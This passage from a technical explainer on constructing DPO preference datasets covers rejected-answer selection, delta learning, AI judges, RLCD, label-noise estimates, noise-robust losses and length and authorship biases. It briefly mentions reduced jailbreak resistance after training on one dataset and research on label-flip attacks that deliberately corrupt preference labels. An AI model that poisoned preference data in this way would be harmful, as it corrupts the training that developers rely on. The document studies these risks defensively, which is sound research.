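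To find out whether the chosen or the rejected answer was responsible, they ranked each answer by its reward relative to the other answers to the same prompt. If $\mu$ is the mean reward for the prompt and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, an answer at $\mu - 2\sigma$ is poor but not an extreme outlier. From 200 answers per prompt, they took the best, the worst and the answers nearest to five positions from $\mu - 2\sigma$ to $\mu + 2\sigma$. They then trained each model on each of the 21 possible pairings of these seven answers. In most cases the best pairing was a chosen answer at $\mu + 2\sigma$ and a rejected one at $\mu - 2\sigma$.

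Repeating part of the experiment with 400 answers per prompt gave these scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct when the chosen answer was always the best one:

| Reward of the rejected answer | Length-corrected score |
|---|---|
| Lowest of 400 | 42.0 |
| $\mu - 2\sigma$ | 49.1 |
| $\mu - \sigma$ | 48.3 |
| $\mu$ | 48.2 |
| $\mu + \sigma$ | 42.3 |
| $\mu + 2\sigma$ | 28.4 |

Rejected answers anywhere from the mean down to two standard deviations below it worked about equally well. The results support avoiding both the extreme low end and rejected answers nearly as good as the chosen one, but give much weaker support to $\mu - 2\sigma$ as a precise target.

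Xiao and colleagues explain the failure of the worst answer with extreme-value theory. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the expected lowest of $n$ rewards for large $n$ is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{j \le n} r(y_j)\Big] \approx \mu - \sigma\sqrt{2 \log n}$$

The lowest reward keeps falling as $n$ grows, and the highest rises by the same amount. They argue that such a wide gap saturates the loss, leaving the model little to learn from except the peculiarities of outliers. In line with this, pairs of best and worst answers produced the lowest training loss of the six datasets they compared, but did not give the best results.

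This account is plausible but incomplete, because the formula uses the gap between the reward model's scores, which do not appear in the DPO loss. A simpler explanation is that the worst of 400 answers probably has some obvious fault, such as breaking off halfway or repeating itself. A pair with that answer as the rejected one would teach the policy as little as the zinc rewrite full of exclamation marks.

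In practice, they propose using the worst of five random answers as the rejected one and the best of all $n$ as the chosen one. They describe the worst of five as a stand-in for $\mu - 2\sigma$, although under a normal distribution it lies on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The method works anyway, as the similar scores in the middle of the table would suggest. As $n$ rose from 5 to 200, scores improved for all four models, apart from a slight drop for Llama-3-8B-Instruct after 100. But for a prompt set the size of *UltraFeedback*, 200 answers per prompt means generating and scoring almost 13 million texts.

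### Assuming that the larger model is better

The easiest way to choose between two models' answers is to assume that a larger model's answer is better than a smaller one's. A developer has a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer each prompt once, and always marks the larger model's answer as chosen.

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether this works even when both models are weak. They proposed that the model being trained can learn from the difference in quality between two answers (the delta), even if neither is better than what it could write itself.

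In a small experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Llama model was trained to prefer answers with three bold section headings over answers with two. Its average rose from 5.9 headings per answer to 81.1, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. Training the model to imitate the three-heading answers instead reduced the average to 4.4. Preference training had pushed the model toward more headings, far beyond the number in either example. It would presumably also amplify a difference that nobody intended.

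Geng and colleagues took the prompts for their main experiment from Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3's developers had collected answers from much larger models and paid about $10,000 for GPT-4o to score them. Geng and colleagues instead had the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5 write every chosen answer and the 1.5-billion version write every rejected one. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter starting model with DPO and averaged its results on 11 benchmarks. The average rose from 57.2 to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data. The model that wrote the chosen answers scored 57.5.

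Model size was a fair substitute for a judge. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of the pairs, and training on GPT-4o's labels instead gave an average of 62.9. However, the assumption that the larger model gives the better answer can only hold on average. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) distinguishes the difference in capability between the two models from the difference in quality within a given pair, which can vary enormously. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) checked size-based labels against reference answers, which could rank only a quarter or less of the pairs. Among those pairs, the labels were right for 84.5% to 89.1% in agentic tasks but only about two-thirds in reasoning tasks.

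Geng and colleagues then built datasets from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models. Results improved as the average quality gap between chosen and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 points on a five-point scale, then levelled off. Better chosen answers added little once the model that wrote them was about as capable as the policy. This is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' conclusion that the chosen answer matters most, although the two groups used different benchmarks and varied quality in different ways. Two pairings made the policy worse. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model for the chosen answers, with either the 32-billion or the 14-billion model for the rejected ones. In both cases the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers fell together, which may be especially harmful when both answers are better than the policy's own.

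### Why two weak models can teach a stronger one

Geng and colleagues also proved a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Suppose the correct way to classify an input is a direction $\theta^*$ in a space with many dimensions. The chosen labels come from a model with direction $\theta_c$ and the rejected labels from a less accurate one with direction $\theta_r$. All three vectors have length one, and a model is more accurate the closer its direction is to $\theta^*$. With a simplified preference loss, the average training step moves the student along $\theta_c - \theta_r$, and

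$$\langle \theta_c - \theta_r,\, \theta^* \rangle = \cos(\theta_c, \theta^*) - \cos(\theta_r, \theta^*) > 0$$

The step therefore has a component in the correct direction whenever the first model is more accurate than the second, however poor both are. The rest of the step is error, which does harm when it reinforces the student's existing errors. This rarely happens, because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. In a space of more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of pairs of models that are 70% and 60% accurate would improve a student that is 80% accurate.

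The proof assumes that the two models' errors point in random directions. Real models from one family also differ in consistent ways, such as how often they use lists, and the most recent criticism starts from these differences.

### Delta learning in Olmo 3 and afterwards

The Allen Institute for AI adopted the method for its next generation of open models. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers first tried having better models write the answers in their older, judge-based pipeline, but saw no improvement. Results improved only after they selected the judged pairs for a wider difference in quality. They then combined these pairs with delta-learning pairs because the two kinds improved different skills.

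The delta-learning pairs used for Olmo 3 were no longer weak data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) lists the original pairing as Qwen3-32B's answers preferred over Qwen3-0.6B's, and Qwen3-32B is far larger than the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. The developers still assumed that the larger model writes better answers, but they no longer limited the pairs to small models.

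In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) found that models trained on the resulting dataset, Dolci, were worse at resisting jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards) than models that had only had supervised fine-tuning. Dolci mixes both kinds of pair, so the finding doesn't show which kind is responsible.

Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested the method more directly. They took a dataset built from many models' answers and a judge's rankings, kept its prompts, and replaced every pair of answers with one from Qwen3-4B as the preferred answer and one from Qwen3-0.6B as the rejected answer. They then trained six models from four families on each version. All six improved on average with the original data. With the regenerated data, three got worse, and the other three stayed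 level or gained much less. The prompts had been chosen for the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which gained 4.8 points across four benchmarks with the original data. When the data came from a single pair of models, its score fell by 0.1 points, averaged over several such pairs.

They trace the problem to the habits of the two generators. Let $p_c$ be the share of the larger model's answers that have some irrelevant feature, such as a bulleted list, and $p_r$ the share for the smaller model. If the two models write independently, someone who looks only at that feature and guesses which answer was chosen will be right with probability

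$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses lists in 80% of its answers and the smaller one in 30%, a guess based on lists alone is right 75% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change this. With a larger pool of models, one that often uses lists supplies the chosen answer for some prompts and the rejected answer for others, so lists are less useful for predicting which answer was chosen. Consistent with this, Curci and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance for most of the models by adding more generators, still without a judge.

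Geng and colleagues got a different result with the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, where their weak pairs gave an average of 55.0 and the original preference data 54.8. The two studies differ in the size of the policy and in the generators, so it is unclear when a single pair of models is enough. Using two models from the same family does not guarantee an improvement. In *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models*, preferring the outputs of a 7-billion-parameter search model to those of a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family did not improve a stronger student, possibly because the two models had adapted to tasks of different difficulty.

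### Giving the judge a written principle

Written principles can guide comparisons as well as the edits used in degradation. The idea goes back to Constitutional AI, which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in 2022. According to Bell and colleagues, a model first criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, called the constitution, and learns from the revisions. It then goes through reinforcement learning based on preferences from an AI judge instead of people.

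Bell and colleagues followed this procedure, using DPO in the last stage. They took 4,000 prompts from a dataset designed to provoke unsafe answers and had a fine-tuned Mistral-7B model answer each one once at temperature 0.6 and once at 0.9. For each pair, they drew one principle at random from a constitution of ten, and GPT-4.1-mini chose the answer that fitted it better.

The researchers did this for two constitutions, one mostly about clarity and detail, the other also covering harm and fairness. The two models scored almost the same on a test of general knowledge, but on 100 provocative prompts, the researchers found harmful or violent suggestions in 37% of the first model's answers and 11% of the second's. The choice of principles clearly mattered, but the constitutions also guided the earlier revisions, so the judge's comparisons may explain only part of the difference.

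Degradation creates a difference between two answers on a written principle, but a judge has to find one in the answers it is given, and there may not be one. Suppose the policy mentions the strength of the evidence in one out of ten answers to questions like the one about zinc. Two independent samples will then differ on that principle for only 18% of prompts, and for 81% neither will mention the strength of the evidence. Eight samples raise the chance of getting at least one answer of each kind to 57%, but require generating four times as many answers. With degradation, an editor model can attempt the change in any text that follows the principle.

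A model judging two answers may pick one even if it finds no relevant difference between them. When Bell and colleagues scored candidate principles for their constitutions, they let the model answer that a principle was not relevant to a pair. The prompt for the preference data only let it choose one of the two answers, and GPT-4.1-mini failed to choose in 24 of 4,000 cases for one constitution and 26 for the other. Some of the remaining labels are probably based on differences unrelated to the principle.

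## How often the rejected answer is not worse

Degradation and model comparison both produce some wrongly labeled pairs, but for different reasons. An editor model may fail to add the intended flaw, as in the zinc rewrite that dropped the words "the evidence is weak" but kept the reasons for saying so. It may also add the flaw but improve something else, because language models tend to tidy what they rewrite. A reader may then prefer the edited answer, with its clearer sentences and missing caveat, to the original. Sometimes the human text is so poor that the edit improves it.

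Two answers from the same model are often about equally good, so the choice of which one to label as rejected is arbitrary. People disagree about which answer is better, and a judge model may change its choice when the order of the answers is reversed. If the smaller model's answer is always labeled as rejected, the label is wrong whenever that answer is better.

A pair whose answers are equally good does less damage than one whose rejected answer is better, because it pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction rather than the wrong one.

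### Measured error rates

Nath, Volozin and colleagues (2025) report in *DPL* that GPT-4 rated the two answers about equally in roughly 17% of *UltraFeedback* pairs. A developer who turns these ratings into preference pairs has to drop the tied pairs or choose a winner arbitrarily.

Human labels are noisy too. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT in 2022, its labellers agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. If every pair had a correct answer and labellers made independent mistakes, each labeller would be wrong about 16% of the time. Some of the disagreement presumably reflects differences in taste.

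Judges have particular trouble with pairs of similar quality. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues, who created the benchmark MT-Bench, had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice and showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times for only about 65% of the pairs. It would probably have been more consistent on answers of clearly different quality, but many recipes have a judge compare two samples from one model.

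Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) compared model judges with people on safety comparisons in *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation*. GPT-4 agreed with 85.2% of the human labels in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and 87.4% of those on 1,000 further pairs that the researchers had people label. The open model Llama-2-70B agreed with 62.3% and 66.2%. Today's judges are probably better than either, although disagreement among people limits how high such figures can go.

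*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimated noise in five public datasets with Cleanlab, a program that uses a trained classifier's predictions to flag suspicious labels. It flagged 1.4% of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, 3.6% in HelpSteer, 6.1% in UltraFeedback, 39.0% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 47.8% in SHP, which infers preferences from votes on Reddit.

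The two highest figures probably overstate the problem. Pan, Yang and colleagues treat each answer separately, so the program could flag a good answer that lost narrowly to a better one, even though the pair was labelled correctly. A classifier that had learned nothing would disagree with about half the labels, so the SHP figure of nearly half may reflect how hard its preferences are to predict from a single answer rather than how many are wrong.

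The published checks of degraded human texts are tiny. *StoryAlign* checked 20 samples, and even a perfect result would be compatible with an error rate of up to 14%. The best large-scale evidence on labels that come from an instruction is for RLCD, which doesn't start from a human text.

### Labels from contrasting prompts

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) introduced reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation, a way to train a model to follow principles such as harmlessness without human labels. The existing method, reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), samples two answers from the same prompt and has a model label them. Yang and colleagues thought such answers were often too similar for a weak model to rank.

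In one example, a user wants to make a damaging claim about another person, and both sampled answers help. LLaMA-7B, the 7-billion-parameter model used as the judge, still gave one of them a 57.7% chance of being better, which is further from 50% than its estimates for most of the pairs.

RLCD uses two versions of the prompt instead. One has a phrase such as "(harmless, helpful response)" just before the assistant's answer begins, and the other has "(harmful, unhelpful response)" in the same place. RLCD labels the answer to the first as chosen and the answer to the second as rejected, with no further check. Yang and colleagues wrote 16 pairs of phrases for harmlessness, one for helpfulness and three for story outlines. They kept the wording of the two versions as similar as possible so that the answers would differ mainly in the intended way.

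They generated data from about 40,000 prompts for each task, once with LLaMA-7B and once with LLaMA-30B. In both cases they trained a reward model on the pairs and then used reinforcement learning to train LLaMA-7B. They estimated label accuracy with a separate reward model trained on human preferences. They used GPT-4 to compare the final models on 1,000 prompts per task.

| Prompts and size of the data-generating model | RLAIF labels correct | RLCD labels correct | GPT-4 preferred the RLCD-trained model |
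|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, 7B | 44% | 54% | 84.8% |
| Harmlessness, 30B | 46% | 60% | 60.3% |
| Helpfulness, 7B | 56% | 68% | 85.4% |
| Helpfulness, 30B | 66% | 74% | 47.8% |

RLCD's labels were more accurate every time, but by this measure 26% to 46% of them were still wrong. The true error rates could be quite different, because the reward model used for this measure was imperfect and the people who labeled its training data followed somewhat different instructions.

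RLCD's advantage in the final models shrank when the 30B model generated the data instead of the 7B model. For story outlines, GPT-4 preferred the RLCD-trained model 78.5% of the time at 7B but only 35.9% at 30B. People also compared 200 outputs per task, giving each pair of answers scores that added up to 9. On helpfulness, they favored RLCD by 5.88 to 3.12 at 7B but only 4.51 to 4.49 at 30B.

To isolate the effect of the labels, Yang and colleagues kept RLCD's pairs of answers but had the model that generated them relabel them as a judge. With a 7B model, GPT-4 preferred the version trained on the original labels 75.8% to 88.8% of the time. With a 30B model, the range was 36.4% to 54.6%, so the judge's labels were about as good or better. Labelling answers by the instruction that produced them seems to help most when no capable judge is available, and a developer today would normally have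 a much better judge than LLaMA-30B.

### Why a contrasting prompt isn't a guarantee

Yang and colleagues also analysed label accuracy with a simple model. They assumed that the quality of answers to a prompt follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that a judge misreads each answer's quality by an independent error of the same typical size. The judge then labels two samples from one prompt correctly 75% of the time, but only 52.8% of the time when their true qualities differ by 0.2 or less.

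If contrasting prompts separate the average qualities by $d$, a label based on the prompts is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A separation of 3 gives 98%. RLCD's measured accuracy of 74% would correspond to a separation of only about 0.9, and its 54% to about 0.14. On these figures, the prompts changed the answers much less than chance did.

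Under the same model, editing a text should give more accurate labels than writing two answers separately, because an edited copy keeps most of the original's strengths and weaknesses. If the qualities of the two versions have correlation $\rho$, the denominator becomes $\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$. At $\rho = 0.9$, a separation of $d = 0.9$ would give a correct label about 98% of the time instead of 74%. This argument is only theoretical, since both $d$ and $\rho$ are unknown for edited human texts, and $d$ would be close to zero if the editor often failed to add the intended flaw.

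Liu and colleagues made the practical objection to RLCD. Sampling is random and models sometimes misunderstand instructions, so the answer to the negative prompt may not be worse. Their method, DLMA, therefore generates pairs as RLCD does and then scores them. If $p_+$ and $p_-$ are the two prompts and $y_+$ and $y_-$ the answers to them, the score is

$$R = \log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid p_+)}{\pi(y_+ \mid p_-)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid p_+)}{\pi(y_- \mid p_-)}$$

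The first term is large when the positive prompt makes $y_+$ much more probable than the negative prompt does. The second term is the same quantity for $y_-$. A negative score therefore suggests that $y_-$ is the better answer.

For Llama-2-7B, the sign of this score matched the human label on 79.4% of the 1,000 labelled pairs. When the researchers asked the same model in words which response was better, its answer matched the label only 56.8% of the time. GPT-4 also preferred the response to the positive prompt more often when the score was higher. On PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, it did so in 35% of pairs with scores between 0 and 10, and in 80% of pairs with scores above 30. The other 65% of the low-scoring pairs may include ties, so GPT-4 did not necessarily prefer the response to the negative prompt in all of them.

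DLMA keeps the doubtful pairs and their labels. It limits $R$ to a fixed range, multiplies it by a constant and subtracts the result from the scaled margin in the DPO loss. A pair with a higher score then has to reach a larger margin before its influence on training fades. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model trained this way won 30% of the time against one trained without the scores, lost 17% and tied 53%.

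However, the score is of little use for degraded human texts. When Liu and colleagues applied it to PKU-SafeRLHF's existing answers, which Llama-2-7B had not generated from the two prompts, it matched the human labels 51.0% of the time, about the same as guessing. A developer who starts from human writing therefore needs a separate judge to check the edits.

### What random flips do to the margin

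The DPO loss makes it possible to calculate how noise changes what the policy should learn. Suppose that every chosen answer was originally better beyond doubt, and that chance then flips a fraction $e$ of the labels. If $u$ is the scaled margin in favor of the better answer, the average loss is

$$-(1-e)\log\sigma(u) - e\log\sigma(-u)$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(u) = 1 - e$, so the best scaled margin, which is also the log-odds that the better answer wins, is

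$$u^* = \ln\frac{1-e}{e}$$

When a fraction $e$ of the labels is wrong, the log-odds that a label is correct are $\ln((1-e)/e)$, which is 1.39 when 20% are wrong and 2.94 when 5% are. *ROPO* (2024) proves the general version, in which a true preference probability $P$ becomes $P + (1-2P)e$. If 70% of people prefer an answer and 20% of the labels are flipped, the policy learns a probability of 62% instead. If people split evenly on a pair, the probability stays at 50%.

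These targets are larger than they look. With $\beta = 0.1$, a scaled margin of 1.39 means that the ratio between the two answers' probabilities has changed by a factor of about a million. Many training runs end long before that, so the speed of learning may matter more than the final target. At the start of training, random flips multiply the average step by $1-2e$. The policy still learns in the right direction, but at 60% of full speed when 20% of pairs are flipped and 90% when 5% are.

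The calculation assumes the policy has to treat many similar pairs alike, so that the correct labels outweigh the flipped ones. A large model trained repeatedly on a small dataset can instead memorise each pair, including the mislabelled ones.

### When every label is certain

As $e$ approaches zero, $\ln((1-e)/e)$ grows without limit, so clean labels cause a different problem. Azar and colleagues at Google DeepMind described it when they proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO). If one answer always beats another, the Bradley-Terry model can represent this only with an infinite difference in reward. As Nath and colleagues restate, the policy then has to push the rejected answer's probability towards zero. The penalty for moving away from the reference model no longer limits this, whatever the finite value of $\beta$, because an infinite margin multiplied by a small number is still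 infinite.

Most preference datasets, not only those built from degraded texts, contain one label per pair, so the loss is the same whether 60% of people would prefer the chosen answer or everyone would. *Simultaneous Reward Distillation and Preference Learning* (2024) shows that when a dataset contains near-ties, some policies that minimise the DPO loss give high probability to tokens that never appear in a preferred answer.

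Degradation may make the problem worse by removing disagreement between pairs. When model outputs are compared, an answer that states the strength of the evidence may win some comparisons and lose others, which keeps the margin finite. In a degraded dataset, that answer always wins, so the margin can keep growing. The number of passes through the data limits the damage in practice, as does each pair's weight in the gradient, which falls to about 0.05 at a scaled margin of 3.

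Some experimental evidence suggests that large margins cause overfitting. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) estimated how much each of 5,000 *UltraFeedback* pairs would help on held-out pairs. They divided the pairs into thirds by this score and continued training on each third separately. Training on the highest-scoring third kept raising the average held-out margin, but the held-out loss fell at first and then rose. They conclude that a few margins had become very large while many others shrank. Training on the lowest-scoring third pushed the average held-out margin below zero, which they take as a sign of noisy or ambiguous labels. Which pairs helped also depended on the model, so finding bad labels isn't enough to remove noise.

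### Losses that allow for noise

IPO gives the margin a finite target. As *An Overview and Discussion on Using Large Language Models for Implementation Generation* (2025) explains, it replaces the nonlinear transformation of preference probabilities that DPO inherits with a linear one. The resulting loss for a pair with margin $m$ is

$$\left(m - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With $\beta = 0.1$, the target margin is 5 regardless of how certain the label is. If a fraction $e$ of the labels are randomly flipped, the target falls to $5(1-2e)$, which is 3 when 20% of the labels are wrong.

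Label smoothing changes DPO less. The developer chooses a small number $\varepsilon$ and trains on each pair as if its label had that probability of being wrong:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) + \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)$$

The scaled margin now has a finite target of $\ln((1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon)$, even if every label is correct. A developer whose degraded pairs are correctly labeled could set $\varepsilon$ to 0.05, which gives a target of 2.94.

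Robust DPO looks similar but has a different purpose. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w, y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The minus sign subtracts the expected effect of the flipped labels. If $\varepsilon$ equals the true flip rate, the expected loss equals the DPO loss on clean data. This correction also brings back the infinite target when the true preferences are certain. Label smoothing therefore suits clean pairs that might cause overfitting, while robust DPO suits plentiful pairs with random errors.

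Robust DPO also requires an estimate of the flip rate. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) assumes the developer knows the rate, but in practice tunes it by cross-validation. The *Guide* suggests that most human annotation has a flip rate between 5% and 20%, but some of the estimates above are higher. At 50%, the denominator is zero because the labels contain no information.

Neither correction works especially well in recent comparisons. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports experiments with up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset flipped at random. Performance fell more slowly with label smoothing and robust DPO than with ordinary DPO, but it still dropped noticeably at the higher rates. With no added noise, label smoothing can do worse than ordinary DPO. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) trained three models on *UltraFeedback*, and label smoothing won only 45% to 46% of comparisons with ordinary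 DPO on AlpacaEval 2.

A single correction treats every pair as equally doubtful, so newer methods are designed to identify the more doubtful ones. Cho, Ahn and Yun compare each pair's scaled margin with a running average during training. A margin far above the average suggests that the label is correct, one far below it suggests that the label is flipped, and one close to it suggests a tie. The loss has a term for each case, which raises the margin for a correct label, lowers it for a flipped label and keeps it near zero for a tie. Each term is weighted by how well its case fits the pair.

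Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, their method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. The lead may depend on the judge. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the 7-billion-parameter models on AlpacaEval 2, the figures were 56.75% for their method and 56.5% for ROPO.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Mitigating Corruption, Overoptimization, and Verbosity Simultaneously in Offline and Online RLHF/DPO*, instead add an unknown error $\xi_i$ to the reward difference of each pair $i$ and estimate it during training. A penalty of $\lambda|\xi_i|$ keeps most of these estimates at zero. Their formula implies that, when $\lambda$ is below 1, no pair's weight can exceed $\lambda$. Ordinary DPO gives a weight close to 1 to a pair when the policy ranks the rejected answer far above the chosen one, and such pairs are often mislabelled.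 They prove that, under their assumptions about the noise, the policy's error shrinks with more data at the same rate as in the best known results for clean data.

### Random and systematic errors

More data can make up for random errors. Flipping a random fraction $e$ of the pairs multiplies the average step by $1-2e$ but leaves its random variation about the same. A developer therefore needs roughly $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many pairs for the same precision, which is 1.2 times as many when 5% are flipped, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

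Reward models tolerate a good deal of random noise. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), average accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7% when half the training labels were arbitrary. If arbitrary labels are right half the time, about a quarter of all labels were wrong.

Systematic errors don't average out, because they recur in the same kind of pair. The RLAIF labels for harmlessness from the 7B model were right only 44% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Yang and colleagues suggest that a small model asked which answer is "less harmful" may react to the word "harmful" and pick the worse one. More labels from that judge would teach the mistake more reliably. Judges that favor longer answers or their own writing make systematic errors too.

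The noise-robust losses offer limited protection here. Robust DPO assumes that every label is equally likely to flip. PLC-DPO relies on margins that the policy learned from the same labels, so a consistent error can appear correct. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which an attacker chooses which labels to flip. Its methods limit the effect of the attack, but their guarantees still include a term for the remaining bias.

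Using several judges helps only when they make different mistakes. To build a small set of clean pairs for a comparison, *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) reversed a label only if three different language models all judged it wrong. This requirement guards against one model's occasional errors, but not against a preference that all three share.

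In degraded data, systematic errors are likely to cluster by principle. An editor told to break the rule "keep the answer short" may add useful details, and many readers would prefer the longer version. Suppose that this principle accounts for 8% of the pairs and that it contains all the mislabelled pairs, which make up 5% of the dataset. Then 62.5% of its pairs are reversed, and the policy learns the opposite of what the developer wanted. A random check of 50 pairs from the dataset would include only about four from that principle, so a developer who has stored the principle with each pair should check a sample for each principle.

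## What else differs between the chosen and the rejected answer

If the chosen answers in a dataset are better and longer than the rejected ones, DPO can lower its loss by making the policy's answers better, longer, or both. The policy can therefore learn to write longer answers even if every label is correct. Unlike the effect of random label errors, this bias doesn't average out as the dataset grows.

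### What a pair reveals about two features

A small linear model shows how this happens. Suppose that an answer's reward is a weighted sum of two features, quality $q$ and length $\ell$:

$$r(x,y) = a\,q(x,y) + b\,\ell(x,y)$$

Training sets the weights $a$ and $b$, which both start at zero. Because the loss uses only the difference between the two rewards, all it gets from a pair is

$$r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) = a\,\Delta q + b\,\Delta\ell$$

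where $\Delta q$ and $\Delta\ell$ are the differences in quality and length. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, analyse DPO in this form, separating the features that determine which answer is better from "spurious" ones that merely accompany them.

Suppose that in every pair the chosen answer is one unit better and two units longer. Every pair then depends on the same sum, $a + 2b$, where $a$ is the weight on quality and $b$ is the weight on length. The weights $a=5, b=0$ and $a=1, b=2$ both give a total of 5, so adding more pairs of this kind cannot distinguish between them.

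Each step of gradient descent changes the weights in proportion to the differences, so $b$ grows twice as fast as $a$, and training ends at $a=1, b=2$. Length then accounts for four fifths of the scaled margin. If this model compares a good short answer with a padded one that is one unit worse and two units longer, it scores the good answer 3 points lower.

If an edit lowers quality by one unit and doesn't change length, the pair depends only on $a$, and $b$ stays at zero. This is the main theoretical argument for degradation, but it holds only if the edit changes nothing else.

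Making the chosen answer longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half is not always enough. Moya and colleagues describe two ways in which an irrelevant feature gains weight. It may differ in one direction on average, or it may be correlated with the difference in quality. For small margins, a second-order expansion of the loss gives the best weights as roughly

$$(a, b) \approx 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

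where $\mu$ holds the average differences and $\Sigma$ the average products of the differences. Suppose that half the chosen answers are much better ($\Delta q = 3$) and one unit longer, and the other half are slightly better ($\Delta q = 1$) and one unit shorter. Length differs by zero on average, but the formula gives $a=1$ and $b=-1$, so training favors short answers. A preference for brevity raises the margin on the close pairs and lowers it on the easy ones, which brings both to 2.

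### Authorship as a shortcut

When an editor model degrades a human text, the rejected answer differs from the chosen one both in the added flaw and in having passed through a model. Every pair in the dataset has this second difference, whereas each flaw appears only in the pairs for its own principle.

We can use the linear model to estimate roughly how much this matters. Suppose a dataset covers 50 principles equally, and each flaw is a difference of size 1 that appears in one pair in 50. Each flaw then averages 0.02 over all the pairs, while the editor's traces, with size $s$ in every pair, average $s$. The first training step sets each weight in proportion to the average difference, so the flaw adds $0.02$ to a pair's margin and the traces add $s^2$, up to a common factor. The traces therefore contribute more whenever $s$ is above about 0.14, or a seventh of the size of the flaw. Later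 steps will change these proportions, but a small difference found in every pair can compete with a much larger one found in only a few.

Research on detecting machine-revised text shows that models can learn such traces from very similar data. In *HLPD*, Dai, Jiang and Deng (2025) paired human-written texts with versions that GPT-3.5-Turbo had polished, expanded, rewritten or generated. They used a DPO-based loss to train a language model to prefer the human version. To test a new text, they compared its probability under the trained model with the probabilities of slightly altered versions.

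They measured success by AUROC, the chance that the detector ranks a random machine-revised text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector averaged 0.91 on texts rewritten by GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. It averaged 0.95 on texts that GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revised under varied instructions, some asking for human-like writing.

Dai and colleagues altered the DPO loss to separate the two kinds of text faster. But a version with the usual logistic function and a fixed $\beta$ averaged 0.88 on revisions by DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 0.94 for the full method and 0.35 with no preference training. So something close to ordinary DPO is enough to learn authorship when the pairs reward it.

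These revisions usually changed whole passages, so they probably left far more traces than the one-sentence edit to the zinc answer. The detector was also weaker on biomedical text, with an AUROC of 0.74 for GPT-4o's rewrites. The results show that a model can learn to recognize authorship from pairs like these, but they don't show that it would do so when each pair also contains a deliberate flaw.

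A policy that learns the shortcut moves toward human phrasing, which the developer of a fiction model might welcome. But a pair influences training less as its margin grows, regardless of why it grows. If most of the margin comes from authorship, the pair can lose its influence before the policy learns to avoid the flaw.

The flaws may also be too uniform. An editor model that hides the strength of the evidence in a thousand answers may begin most of them with "In trials", as the good zinc rewrite did. The policy could then learn to avoid those two words and still leave out the caveat. Using several editor models and several wordings of each instruction makes any one habit a less reliable clue. Authorship will probably remain a clue, however. Dai and colleagues' detector learned from one model's revisions and still recognised those of others, so some traces must be common to many models.

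### What judges favor besides quality

Comparing model outputs avoids the contrast between human and machine text, but often introduces a contrast between two models. If the stronger model always supplies the chosen answer, the chosen and rejected answers also differ consistently in style, as Curci and colleagues' calculation about bulleted lists showed. Drawing both chosen and rejected answers from many models reduces this bias.

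More varied answers do not correct a biased judge, because the bias is in the labels rather than in the selection of answers. If the judge's scores depend on both quality and length, DPO will fit the judge's choices best by giving length some weight, even if the dataset contains every combination of the two.

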